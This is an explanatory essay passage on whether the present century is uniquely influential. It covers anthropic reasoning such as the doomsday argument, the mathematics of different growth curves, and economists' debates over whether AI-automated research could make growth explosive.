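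The correction matters even more when one of the possible futures is infinite. Suppose someone assigns a 10% chance to this century being the last, a 40% chance to growth lasting a million centuries, and a 50% chance to growth never ending. The prior that this century is the most influential of those that remain is then at least 10%, because it must be the most influential if no other century remains. The million-century case adds 40% of roughly one in a million, and the endless case adds zero or something more, depending on how one treats infinite series. Using 1/E(N) would instead give a prior of zero, because the expected number of centuries is infinite.

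The same holds for being early. If this century is the last, someone placed at random is certain to be in the first three centuries, so her overall chance of being there is at least 10%. This is strange reassurance, because that 10% comes entirely from the possibility that civilisation is about to end.

### The doomsday argument

If an early position is much more likely in a short series than in a long one, being in an early position seems to be evidence that the series is short. This is the doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed, and which Gott and Holger Nielsen reached independently in somewhat different forms. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen 2019) gives an example. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 100 billion or 100 trillion, and you are the 60-billionth. If you are a random member of the whole population, you are a thousand times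 more likely to have that exact position if the total is 100 billion. Someone who initially gave the smaller total a 5% chance should therefore raise it to 98%.

The rule lowers the probability of an infinite future even more than that of a long finite one. In the example with three possible lengths, the chance of being in the third century is 1/3 if growth lasts three centuries, one in a million if it lasts a million, and zero if it never ends and all centuries count equally. The rule therefore raises the probability that this century is the last from 10% to about 99.999% and lowers the probability of endless growth from 50% to zero. Giving early centuries extra weight could avoid the zero, but one would then no longer be treating oneself as a random member of the series.

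Tabarrok's point that no position in an endless series is special does not prevent this. The astronomer Brian Lacki explains why in *The Noonday Argument* (2021). A random draw from N people has a 1/N chance of picking any particular person, whether she comes first, last or in the middle. The draw counts against large populations because they contain more places, regardless of how close those places are to the beginning.

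Lacki thinks the results of self-sampling are too strong to believe. Self-sampling can count against a large population by factors of more than 10⁴⁰, while the chance that a scientific finding is a hoax might be one in a billion. If astronomers discovered a society that spanned the galaxy, a consistent self-sampler would have to conclude that the astronomers had faked the data. Olum gives the example of a gambler who is about to throw fair dice and will spend any winnings on something that increases the eventual number of people, such as space colonies. By the doomsday argument, she should think herself less likely to win than the dice imply, merely because of what she would do with the money.

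### The rule that favours more observers

Olum, a physicist at Tufts University, defends a second rule, the self-indication assumption, which cancels the doomsday argument. Under this rule, you are more likely to exist in a world with more observers, so you should start by raising the probability of each world in proportion to its population. In Mogensen's example, this makes the population of 100 trillion a thousand times more likely relative to the smaller one. Learning your exact place then makes it a thousand times less likely, which returns you to the probabilities you had before you thought about your position, 5% and 95%.

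Olum's main defence uses a thought experiment from Leslie. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10; if tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom, the philosopher who named both rules, say that heads was 50% likely before you looked at your room number and is 99% likely afterwards. Olum says that you should have been about 99% confident of tails before you looked, because tails creates a hundred times as many people who could be you, and that heads and tails are equally likely after you look.

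Olum supports this by replacing God with an experimenter who has a large pool of volunteers. If she picks people at random, ten on heads or a thousand on tails, then being picked is evidence for tails, and everyone agrees with Olum's numbers. To get Leslie's numbers, she would have to guarantee you a place whichever way the coin fell. She could guarantee places to only ten people, so if there were a thousand in the rooms, most of them would have had no guarantee and could not reason as you do. In God's experiment, everyone's situation is alike, so Olum thinks it must resemble the random draw.

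He also asks what happens as the number of people created on heads gets smaller. On Leslie's view, the chance of heads before you look stays at a half down to one person, then drops to zero when heads creates nobody, whereas on Olum's view it declines smoothly.

These arguments are strong for coins and rooms, but Bostrom objects to what the rule implies in cosmology. He imagines that physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything to two, which the evidence supports equally well. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Almost everyone thinks the philosopher is wrong.

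Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories were equally likely before anyone considered the number of observers. But he suggests that a theory may deserve less initial confidence the more observers it implies. If a stranger promises you $10 tomorrow for $1 today, you will probably refuse, and you will still refuse if he promises $10 million, so your confidence in being paid must shrink as the promise grows. If initial confidence in a theory fell in proportion to the number of observers it implies, this would exactly cancel the advantage of the theory with more observers. This approach helps less with infinite populations, because any theory that implies one would start with zero probability.

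Gunter points out that, without a discount, if one hypothesis implies infinitely many observers and its denial only finitely many, the rule makes the first certain before anyone has looked at the physical evidence. Lacki calls this an absurd level of confidence in the opposite direction from the doomsday argument. He says nobody starts out thinking that a galactic future is 10²⁰ times more likely than extinction in 2100 and then changes their mind on learning what year it is.

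The two rules can still be made to cancel for an endless future by counting only the people who are in our position. Olum counts this way when he says that there are ten ways to be in the first ten rooms after heads and ten after tails. The third century occurs exactly once in each of the three possible futures, so if its population is the same in each, our position favours none of them. Applying the rules in turn would instead mean multiplying by infinity and then by zero, which gives no answer.

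| How long growth lasts | Before considering our position | With self-sampling alone | With both rules, counting only people in our position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three centuries, this one the last | 10% | About 99.999% | 10% |
| A million centuries | 40% | About 0.001% | 40% |
| Forever | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The cancellation requires a single history with a single third century. If an infinite universe contained infinitely many civilisations like ours, each in its third century, the second rule would again make that universe certain.

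### Being partly confident that the future is endless

Giving endless growth a 50% chance does not halve someone's surprise at living so early. If she reasons by self-sampling alone, her early position looks improbable, but it also reduces the chance of endless growth to zero, so endless growth can't explain it. If she uses both rules, she keeps her 50%, but her position is then no evidence against a long finite future either. A future of a million centuries would explain her position as well as an infinite one.

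This second approach seems better, because the first implies that a gambler's plans can affect how her dice land. Being early may still be very improbable on the second approach, but it isn't suspicious, because it doesn't support any rival account of the future.

Being unusually influential may be harder to explain away than being born early. MacAskill accepts the rule that favours more observers and agrees that it defeats the doomsday argument, but points out that it doesn't settle whether we are among the most influential people who will ever live. Mogensen goes further, arguing that under self-sampling such influence is evidence of early extinction. Suppose ten billion people live through a uniquely dangerous period and nobody later has as much at stake. They make up 10% of a population of 100 billion but only 0.01% of 100 trillion, so finding yourself among them raises the chance of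 early extinction from 5% to 98%, just as your place in the birth order did.

Mogensen argues that the second rule cannot also cancel this shift. In his view, knowing that you are here, in a spot that would be occupied whether humanity's future was short or long, already cancels the rule's boost to large populations. Learning your place in the birth order then adds no new evidence, but learning that you are important does. This is disputable, because the same ten billion important people exist in both cases. By Olum's way of counting, there are equally many ways to be one of them, so the probabilities should not change. Mogensen himself leans towards escaping the conclusion by instead becoming much less confident that anything we do can affect the long-run future.

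MacAskill's starting point of one in a million trillion applies only if the future contains a trillion trillion people. Someone who is half confident of endless growth should not start there, because she thinks the future might contain far fewer people or infinitely many. In the infinite case she has no uniform prior to start from, so she has to judge this century's influence by asking what people can do now that people later could not.

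## Which kinds of endless growth make all centuries alike

Tabarrok's conclusion requires that the pace of progress never fall, but growth can be endless and unbounded even if it does. Suppose output rises by one unit every century. It will eventually pass any level, and every century has infinitely many ahead of it. But output doubles in the second century, rises by a tenth in the eleventh and by a hundredth in the hundred-and-first. The early centuries are therefore extraordinary if growth is measured in percentages, even though every century adds the same number of units. So whether centuries are alike depends on both the shape of the growth curve and how growth is measured.

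### Growth at a constant percentage rate

An economy that starts at size Y₀ and grows by 2% a year has this size after t years:

Y(t) = Y₀ × 1.02ᵗ

If an economy starts at size Y₀ and grows 2% a year, the ratio of its size at one date to its size at an earlier date is 1.02 raised to the number of years between them, because Y₀ cancels. The ratio depends on the length of the gap, not on when the gap occurs. Output grows by a factor of 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7.2, over a hundred years, whether they begin in 1900 or ten thousand years later.

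Only exponential growth makes all centuries alike. If an economy grows exponentially, historians in century 40 and century 4,000 who each chart the previous thousand years, with output in their own year set at 100, will draw the same chart. Moving along the curve has the same effect as changing the units of output, so nobody could work out the date from the curve's shape. This property requires equal periods to multiply output by equal factors. Two centuries must then multiply output by the square of what one century does, half a century by the square root, and so on, which is the rule for exponential growth.

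From the third century on, each century also accounts for about 86% of all output to date, just as rooms 3 and 10³⁶ each contained about 86% of all growth to date. Each century's output is the largest so far and no century stands out, so Tabarrok is right about this curve.

Endless growth makes all centuries alike if its rate is constant, even if that rate is low. At 0.2% a year, every century multiplies output by 1.22 and accounts for 18% of output to date. If the rate changes, the centuries before and after the change differ. In Patel's simmer scenario, growth drops from 2% a year to between 0.2% and 0.5% and stays there for the 25,000 years he expects people to be confined to this galaxy. He concludes that no century in such a future has extraordinarily important technological changes. If growth settles at 0.2%, that is true of the 250 slow centuries compared with one another, but each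 of the fast centuries before them, including ours, contained about ten times as many doublings of output.

Deutsch's expectation that knowledge will grow "exponentially or even faster" also allows growth to keep speeding up without ever reaching infinity. If the annual growth rate were 2% in this century, 4% in the next and 6% in the one after, output would multiply by 7.2, 50 and 339 in those centuries. Each century would be the fastest so far, and ours would be remarkable only for growing slowly compared with later ones. This would weaken the growth half of Karnofsky's claim, but it isn't quite what Tabarrok describes either, because later centuries would surpass our growth instead of matching it.

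### Growth that slows but never stops

Now let output equal the cube of the number of centuries since growth began:

Y(n) = n³

If an economy could use only the resources it reached by spreading through space at a steady speed, its output would grow roughly with the cube of time, because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. Output would grow 8-fold during the second century, 1.33-fold during the eleventh and only 1.03-fold during the 101st. The annual growth rate would be 3% after one century, 0.3% after ten and 0.03% after a hundred.

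If output grows as the cube of time, it has no ceiling and passes a trillion after ten thousand centuries, but the early centuries still stand out. At the end of the second century, seven-eighths of all growth so far has happened in the last hundred years. At the end of the 101st, that share is only 3%, and a chronology of science like Asimov's would no longer give most of its pages to recent times.

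Tabarrok could still find a kind of sameness on this curve by measuring time relative to a civilisation's age. At any date, the last tenth of the civilisation's history contains 27% of all its growth so far. Output grows a thousandfold between the ages of one century and ten, and again between ten and a hundred, so eras are alike if each lasts ten times as long as the one before. But a century has a fixed length, and so, roughly, does a human life. Someone born at the end of century 100 might live in an era of thousandfold growth yet see the economy grow by 3% in her lifetime.

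The logarithm is slower still. Take

Y(n) = log₂(n + 1)

which is the power to which one must raise 2 to get n + 1. Output reaches 1 after one century, 2 after three, 3 after seven and 4 after fifteen, and each further unit takes twice as long as the one before. Reaching 20 takes about a million centuries, and reaching 100 takes about 10³⁰. Output still passes every finite level eventually. But the first century adds about seventy times as much as the hundred-and-first, and no later century will ever add as much again.

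Logarithmic growth is the clearest counterexample to the general form of Tabarrok's argument. Progress is unbounded, and every century is near the beginning of an infinite series, like every room in the infinity hotel, yet more progress happens in the first century than in any later one. Deutsch expects knowledge to grow much faster than this. But his reason for thinking that progress can continue forever is that people will always have mistakes left to correct, which would be just as true if they corrected one every thousand years.

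### Growth towards a ceiling

The sigmoid that Tabarrok mentions has a simple standard form, the logistic curve. If K is the ceiling, t is the number of years after the midpoint, and e is the constant 2.718..., then

Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−0.02t))

Long before the midpoint, output grows by about 2% a year. It reaches 27% of the ceiling fifty years before the midpoint and 73% fifty years after, so the middle century contains about 46% of the whole rise. The next three centuries contain 22%, 4% and 0.6%. The curve is symmetrical, so the centuries before the middle one have the same shares in reverse, and the five middle centuries together contain nearly 99% of the rise.

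How much the middle century stands out from its neighbours depends on the early growth rate. That century contains 76% of the whole rise if the early rate is 4% a year, 24% if it is 1%, and 5% if it is 0.2%. So Karnofsky's distinction between a remarkable era and a remarkable century is partly a question of speed. If the sigmoid is slow, the important era lasts for many similar centuries, but if it is fast, most of the rise happens in one or two.

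Output rises most in the middle century, but its percentage growth is faster in earlier centuries. It grows 2.7-fold in the middle century, compared with 5.7-fold in the century before and about 7-fold in earlier ones. By the midpoint, the annual growth rate has already halved to 1%.

They would have had little warning of it. Two and a half centuries before the midpoint, growth on this curve is still 1.99% a year, and no economic statistics could distinguish that from 2%. A long record of steady growth therefore doesn't rule out a slowdown a few centuries ahead.

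Deutsch's claim that progress is unbounded rules out a single sigmoid, but not an endless succession of them. A new field of knowledge might open up whenever an old one was nearly exhausted. If each sigmoid took five centuries and multiplied output by the same factor, growth would look exponential over a long enough period, but individual centuries would differ. Centuries in the steep part of a sigmoid would stand out from their neighbours, though every other sigmoid would have steep centuries too. Tabarrok could accept this with little change to his position. This century would then be one of infinitely many exceptional centuries, even though most centuries would be unexceptional.

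### Growth that reaches infinity on a fixed date

The simplest hyperbolic curve is

Y(t) = C / (T − t)

where C is a constant and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Halving the time left doubles output. Feedback can produce a curve of this kind. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, from the grant-maker that used to go by the name Open Philanthropy, attributes the acceleration of the last 10,000 years to labour, capital and technology, which all increased as output rose and had increasing returns when they increased together.

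With 400 years left before output becomes infinite, output grows by a factor of 1.33 in the next century, 1.5 in the one after, 2 in the third, and without limit in the last. The annual growth rate is 1% with a century left, 2% with fifty years left and 10% with ten. The economy completes its tenth doubling of the final century about 36 days before the end and its twentieth about 50 minutes before.

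Successive doublings are alike on this curve because each takes half the time left when it begins. A chart of output against the fraction of the remaining time that has passed would therefore look the same after every doubling. But centuries are not alike, because the final one contains infinitely many doublings and each earlier century contains at most one.

Tabarrok's claim that everyone before the singularity would still be near the beginning depends on how quickly experience speeds up. He says, admittedly loosely, that the amount of experience can be infinite "as long as it keeps getting faster," but this condition is too weak. His conclusion follows if the first 50 years of the final century contain as much experience as the next 25, the 12.5 after that, and so on. With a constant population, that means people think twice as fast in each period as in the one before.

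But suppose they think only 1.5 times as fast in each new stretch as in the one before. Since each stretch lasts half as long as the previous one, it contains three-quarters as much experience. The speed of thought still rises without limit, but all the stretches together contain only four times as much experience as the first. After ten stretches, 94% of that experience is over, so anyone alive by then is near the end of it.

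The doublings also have to continue all the way to the date T. If growth stopped one day before T, the final century would contain about fifteen doublings, and people living during the fifteenth would be at the end of the series. Karnofsky thinks growth must stop at some point, so he has no reason to accept that everyone in such a century would be near the beginning.

### The share of growth still to come

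Besides comparing one century's growth with another's, we can ask how much of all remaining growth will happen in a given century. A reader proposed this measure in a comment on *Forecasting transformative AI*, where Karnofsky (2021) asks how much evidence someone should demand before believing that AI will transform the world this century.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that a transformation this century would not by itself make this the most important century. Even if AI brings a revolution at least as big as the industrial one, others of that size might follow before a stable civilisation spans the galaxy. Ngo thought the number of these revolutions could change the probability of Karnofsky's claim by a factor of ten, or perhaps a hundred, with little effect on what people should do now. He would have preferred Karnofsky to argue that AI will be extremely important and leave open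 whether anything later will matter more.

Karnofsky agreed that the claims were different and said he had given them separate probabilities. He still thought the stronger claim had a decent chance of being literally true, because AI could fit many centuries' worth of important events into this one. Ngo replied that he could imagine people giving way to some kind of successor this century, with huge room for progress still left in later ones. He suggested comparing this century with the past instead, for example by claiming that it will see more change than the whole period since farming began.

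In reply to Ngo, one reader proposed judging a period's importance by its share of all remaining growth and technological change, since these drive many important events. The reader's example was the thousand years after the Industrial Revolution, which are probably the most important millennium even if it is arbitrary to rank the Industrial Revolution above or below the invention of farming or the arrival of AI. Because the measure ranks periods rather than single events, a century could come first by containing several revolutions, even if none of them was the largest ever. The reader thought it more likely than not that later revolutions would be as important as AI, but saw a good chance that AI would speed things up enough to bring many of them into the same century.

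This answers Ngo's objection well if the remaining growth is finite. If we are at the start of the middle century of the 2% sigmoid, this century contains 63% of the growth still to come, the next contains 30% and the one after that 6%, so this century clearly matters most. One has to calculate every share from the same date, because if people recalculated at the start of each century, that century's share of the remaining growth would climb towards 86% as growth died away. A century that began 450 years after the midpoint would contain 86% of the remaining growth but only about 0.01% of the whole rise.

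Under endless exponential growth, the remaining growth is infinite, so every century's share of it is zero. The share is also zero for every century on the cubic and logarithmic curves, where the early centuries stand out. A share of zero therefore doesn't show that centuries are alike, and it doesn't prove Tabarrok's point. On the hyperbolic curve, every century before the last has a share of zero, and the last has all of it.

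The measure also cannot settle the dispute between Karnofsky and Deutsch. Karnofsky thinks growth has limits, so this century's share could be large, while Deutsch thinks progress is unbounded, which makes the share zero whatever this century is like. Someone who is undecided could take an average. If she gives a 50% chance to endless exponential growth and a 50% chance to the sigmoid with its middle century just starting, she should expect this century to contain about 32% of the remaining growth, all of it from the case where growth has a ceiling.

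A better method for endless growth is to compare centuries directly with each other and ignore the infinite total. On the exponential curve, the second century and the hundred-and-first contain equal numbers of doublings, while on the cubic curve the second contains about seventy times as many as the hundred-and-first. This comparison has a definite answer even though each of the two centuries has a zero share of the total on either curve.

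### Doublings, output and inventions

Percentages are awkward for fast growth because they can't simply be added across years. Two years of 50% growth make 125%, not 100%, whereas doublings can be added. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, thinks percentage rates work badly above about 50% a year and mildly prefers doublings per year, though he allows that some people will find factors of ten more intuitive. Doublings and factors of ten give the same comparison of centuries, because a factor of ten is always about 3.3 doublings, but measuring the amount of output added instead can reverse the result.

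In the table, output is 1 at the start of the exponential curve and at the end of the first century on the other two curves.

| Curve | What one counts | Century 2 | Century 11 | Century 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 2% a year | Doublings | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| | Output added | 45 | 2.5 billion | 6 × 10⁸⁶ |
| Cubic | Doublings | 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.043 |
| | Output added | 7 | 331 | 30,301 |
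| Logarithmic | Doublings | 0.66 | 0.051 | 0.003 |
| | Output added | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.014 |

The two ways of measuring growth disagree most on the cubic curve, where the early centuries are exceptional if one counts doublings and trivial if one counts output added. On the exponential curve, all centuries are equal if one counts doublings, but each is 7.2 times as important as the last if one counts output added. Measured by output, this century would contain about one 64-millionth of the next thousand years' growth, and the last of those ten centuries would contain 86% of it.

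Whether to measure growth by doublings or by the amount of output added depends on why the growth matters. If the economy doubles because twice as many people are living as well as before, the lives added late are worth as much as those added early, so the amount of output is a reasonable guide. If it doubles because the same people have become twice as rich, doublings are probably better, since an extra thousand dollars does less for someone who is already rich. Tabarrok's claim that later centuries will share our distinction fits the second case. In the first case, endless exponential growth would leave this century without that distinction, and Karnofsky could no longer cite the size of its growth as a reason to think it important.

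One could also count major inventions. Patel guesses that an invention as important as the computer might appear every fifty years while the economy grows by 2% a year, and every 500 years if growth falls to 0.2%. He admits that he chose the fifty-year figure only because it seemed plausible. The economy grows about 2.7-fold in either period, so in effect he assumes a fixed number of doublings per invention, and counting inventions this way must give the same answer as counting doublings.

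*The next technological revolution could come this century*, a post that counts technological revolutions throughout history, assumes instead that the waits between revolutions shrink by a constant factor. If one wait lasted a thousand years and the next five hundred, the one after would last two hundred and fifty. Infinitely many revolutions would then occur before a fixed date, just as infinitely many doublings do on the hyperbolic curve, and the final century would again be unlike the rest. The post warns that this rests on very little data and that other evidence should count for much more. With so few revolutions in the record, adding or leaving out a single one could change the pattern considerably.

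Whether an invention counts as major also depends on whether we measure the output it adds in absolute terms or as a share of the economy. After three centuries of growth at 2% a year, the economy is 380 times its original size, so an invention that then raised output by 1% would add nearly four times as much as the whole economy produced at the start. Someone who judged inventions by the absolute output they add would have to rank it above anything from the first century, even though it would equal only half a year's growth at the time.

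## What economic history and growth models say about the curve

Centuries can all be alike only if output keeps growing at the same percentage rate. The evidence on whether it will comes from past growth and from economists' theories about what causes growth.

### Roodman's projection

The projection that Karnofsky uses, in which output becomes infinite this century, comes from David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Roodman assembled estimates of gross world product (GDP for the whole world) from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion. Output therefore doubled about fifteen and a half times in 12,000 years. The first few doublings probably took millennia each, and the latest took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

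He fitted these figures with a rule that ties the growth rate to the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Yᴮ

Here Y is output and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is zero, because the rate never changes, and hyperbolic if B is above zero. In the technical paper behind the post, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long.

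The full version of the rule adds random shocks, such as a plague or an early invention. Among simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC, one reaches infinite output before 3000 BC, while others have not reached it by AD 5000. Simulations that start from the actual output of 2019 vary much less. Their median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is about one in 10⁶⁹. According to Tom Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives an even chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

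These probabilities assume that the rule has the right form, so they don't justify that much certainty about an explosion. Roodman tested the rule by fitting it to the data up to a given date and comparing its forecast with the next figure. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the forecasts. If the rule were right, the misses would be high or low at random instead of clustering.

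Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He thinks the infinity shows that the model leaves out something that starts to matter when growth is extremely fast, perhaps the time people need to adopt an invention. In a similar model, he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, and output exploded and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

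### Steady acceleration or separate jumps

Others doubt that the data show a smooth acceleration. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel examined several sets of estimates and found most of the premodern ones extremely unreliable. For example, the population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC in the economist Michael Kremer's classic 1993 paper seem to trace back to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single jump explains this at least as well as a hyperbolic trend since the invention of farming.

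Paul Christiano agreed in the comments that we can learn very little from the figures for AD 1 to 1500, since an error of 50% in the population of AD 1 could create or remove the apparent acceleration. But he argued that a history made of separate exponential phases has more adjustable numbers than Roodman's rule, which makes a good fit less impressive. Such a history also fits the data badly after 1500, when they are best, because growth kept speeding up. Roodman added that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output, which would mean a B of 1, whereas any B above zero sends output to infinity. Roodman was open to the idea that growth has accelerated in episodes.

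In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky discusses what would follow if Garfinkel were right. He thinks the data fit continuous acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously, and that his conclusions would hold without it, with somewhat weaker support. If growth has jumped to a much faster rate before, it could do so again. He cites a 2000 paper in which the economist Robin Hanson treated history as a series of exponential phases and extrapolated from the earlier transitions to a next phase in which output doubles in about two weeks or less. Even if output took two years to double and the phase lasted twenty doublings, more than any phase so far, it would be over in forty years.

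Karnofsky admits there is no strong reason to expect such phases to follow a pattern, and Hanson had very few transitions to work from. But Hanson's model helps Tabarrok no more than Roodman's does, because it implies that today's steady growth is temporary. Garfinkel's single jump fits Tabarrok's view best, because growth could have changed once and then settled permanently at its present rate. Garfinkel does not claim that this happened, and he considers a decline back towards zero possible.

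### The slowdown since the 1960s

The writer Magnus Vinding raised a different objection in an exchange with Karnofsky. By his figures, the world economy grew by about 6% in 1965 and had doubled three times since, but was growing by only about 3% a year when he wrote. In earlier periods, apart from rare fluctuations, the economy had always grown faster after three doublings than before them. He found the same pattern over four doublings when he started from 1955, and tentatively suggested that growth had passed its peak for good.

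Given Roodman's estimate of B, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate, from 6% to about 19%. Instead, it fell by three percentage points. Roodman notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, which accounts for about one of those points.

Karnofsky agreed that the slowdown was important and said it was one reason he called an explosion plausible rather than strongly implied by past growth. From economic trends alone, he would put the chance of an explosion this century at perhaps 5–10%, and only research specifically about AI takes him above 50%. So he gives the long chart much less weight than readers of his series might suppose.

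If Vinding is right, however, the growth half of Karnofsky's claim becomes stronger in another way, because no later century would grow as fast.

### Why growth speeds up or fades

Economists explain long-run growth mainly by ideas, which any number of people can use at once. Doubling all the workers, tools and buildings in an economy should roughly double its output. If people also learn to get twice as much out of them, output quadruples. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit of each input, including technology, and produces one unit of output, which it invests in all of them. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. By the same arithmetic, it would grow 49-fold in the third.

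Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the economy becomes. Roodman concludes that models of this kind yield steady growth only when economists build it in.

His example leaves out the fact that good ideas tend to become harder to find. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, allowed for this in a model from 1995, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. A simplified version is

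g = c × R / Aᵝ

where A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, R is the amount of research, c is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. What happens to growth depends on whether R keeps up with Aᵝ.

If the amount of research stays the same, the growth rate falls toward zero. With β equal to 1, for example, technology improves by the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total, so the early centuries stand out for their faster growth.

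Technology grows at a steady rate if research grows exactly as fast as Aᵝ. This happens when the number of researchers rises at a constant rate for reasons independent of technology, such as population growth. The growth rate of technology then settles at the growth rate of research divided by β.

Growth becomes explosive if better technology leads to enough extra research. If β is 1, doubling technology would have to more than double the amount of research.

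Computer chips show why steady growth needs more and more research. Their capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) cites an estimate that each researcher's contribution fell eighteenfold over that time. Chipmakers kept up the pace by spending far more on research. These figures imply a β of about 0.2. If β is 1 for technology as a whole, technology grows by 2% a year, and one person in a thousand now does research, then with a constant population everyone would have to be a researcher in about three and a half centuries. After that, growth would slow.

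*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that yearly progress can speed up even as ideas become harder to find, because more people can work at the same time and share what they learn. Something like this probably happened for most of the past 10,000 years, while higher output fed more people. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer brought a matching rise in population. Coefficient Giving argues that this change can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the last 150 years.

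This is a good explanation of why growth stopped accelerating, but it doesn't suggest that growth will stay steady. Davidson says that in the most plausible models, exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at much the same rate. Roodman thinks economists have no equally simple theory of why this happened. One reason may be that a larger share of people went into research, but that share cannot keep rising forever.

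### Whether AI would make growth explosive

AI that could do research might restore the old feedback, with computers taking the place of extra people. Higher output would pay for more computers, which would do more research. Economists disagree about how soon this would speed up growth.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks faster growth is a real possibility but expects "weak links" to delay it. A computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. In an interview with Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026), Jones compared production to a chain of twenty links. Making seventeen of them infinitely strong would leave the chain as weak as the other three.

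In the same interview, he offered a reason why AI might not raise growth. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and the microchip each transformed the American economy, yet growth in income per person stayed near 2% a year. He suggests that each invention kept growth going as the previous one ran out of improvements, and that AI may be the next to do so. This resembles the endless succession of sigmoids that Tabarrok could accept, as long as a new invention always arrives in time.

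Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the history of automation in several American industries to calibrate a model. They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at individual tasks, so handing a task to machines brings a lasting benefit. In many of their simulations, growth eventually reaches 30% a year or more, but Jones says the increase would be hard to notice for about 75 years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from Jones and Tonetti's paper in which output is only 4% higher by 2040.

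In a simple simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), output becomes infinite much sooner, within six years, when software research is fully automated along with 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't change this if the remaining tasks are automated quickly enough. Growth eventually accelerates in both this model and Jones's, so Davidson, Halperin and colleagues disagree with Jones largely about how long the last few tasks will take to automate.

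Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself, even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They estimate that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been tripling every year, so 1% more effort produces about 1% more efficiency. That extra efficiency raises an AI system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, by about 0.065 points. To keep the process going, this gain must add another 1% to research effort, or about 15% per point.

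Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents arrived is 9% per point. At that strength, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.35%, and so on until the effect fades.

The numbers are too uncertain for the gap between 9% and 15% to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate, and research effort still tripling, their formula gives a threshold of about 7%, which AI would already have passed. If research effort has grown faster than they assume, the threshold is higher. They also say the 9% has been rising. In *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the same researchers call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

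Even if AI progress accelerated, economic growth might not, because AI systems could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at the other work that people pay for. An acceleration could also end early if AI speeds up only one of two processes that a system needs, since the other would soon take up nearly all the time. And there may be limits to how much research people or machines can do in parallel. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by Phil Trammell, who co-wrote the September paper, arguing that such limits could delay a singularity even after research is automated.

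### Faster minds and harder problems

Deutsch replies to Vinge that people who think faster can cope with faster innovation, and he cites history in support. He says people have felt since the Enlightenment that innovation was getting out of hand, while their ability to cope with it kept growing. He also sees no reason to treat AI as a break with the past, because the world already has billions of people.

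Deutsch believes that an AI would be the equal of a human scientist but would never think thoughts beyond human reach. Even if he is right, explosive growth in the model requires only a large number of researchers (R). Each extra copy of the AI would raise R just as another scientist would, and copying a program is much quicker than raising and educating a child. His view therefore makes explosive growth easier to believe.

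His point about coping depends on everyone speeding up together. Jones describes a future in which billions of AI agents work a hundred times as fast as people, who might not speed up at all. Experiments and construction would not speed up just because thinking did. To someone who thought a million times as fast, a one-day experiment would seem to last about 2,700 years. She would not feel hurried, but she would spend most of her time waiting. Growth would depend on the experiments.

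The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the intelligence of AI systems could keep growing faster and faster for long enough to produce a singularity. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. The remaining fish are hard for anyone to catch, so AI researchers would face the same difficulty as human ones. He also thinks bottlenecks are likely. If programmers can't speed up a step that takes a tenth of an algorithm's running time, the algorithm can run at most ten times as fast, however much they speed up the rest.

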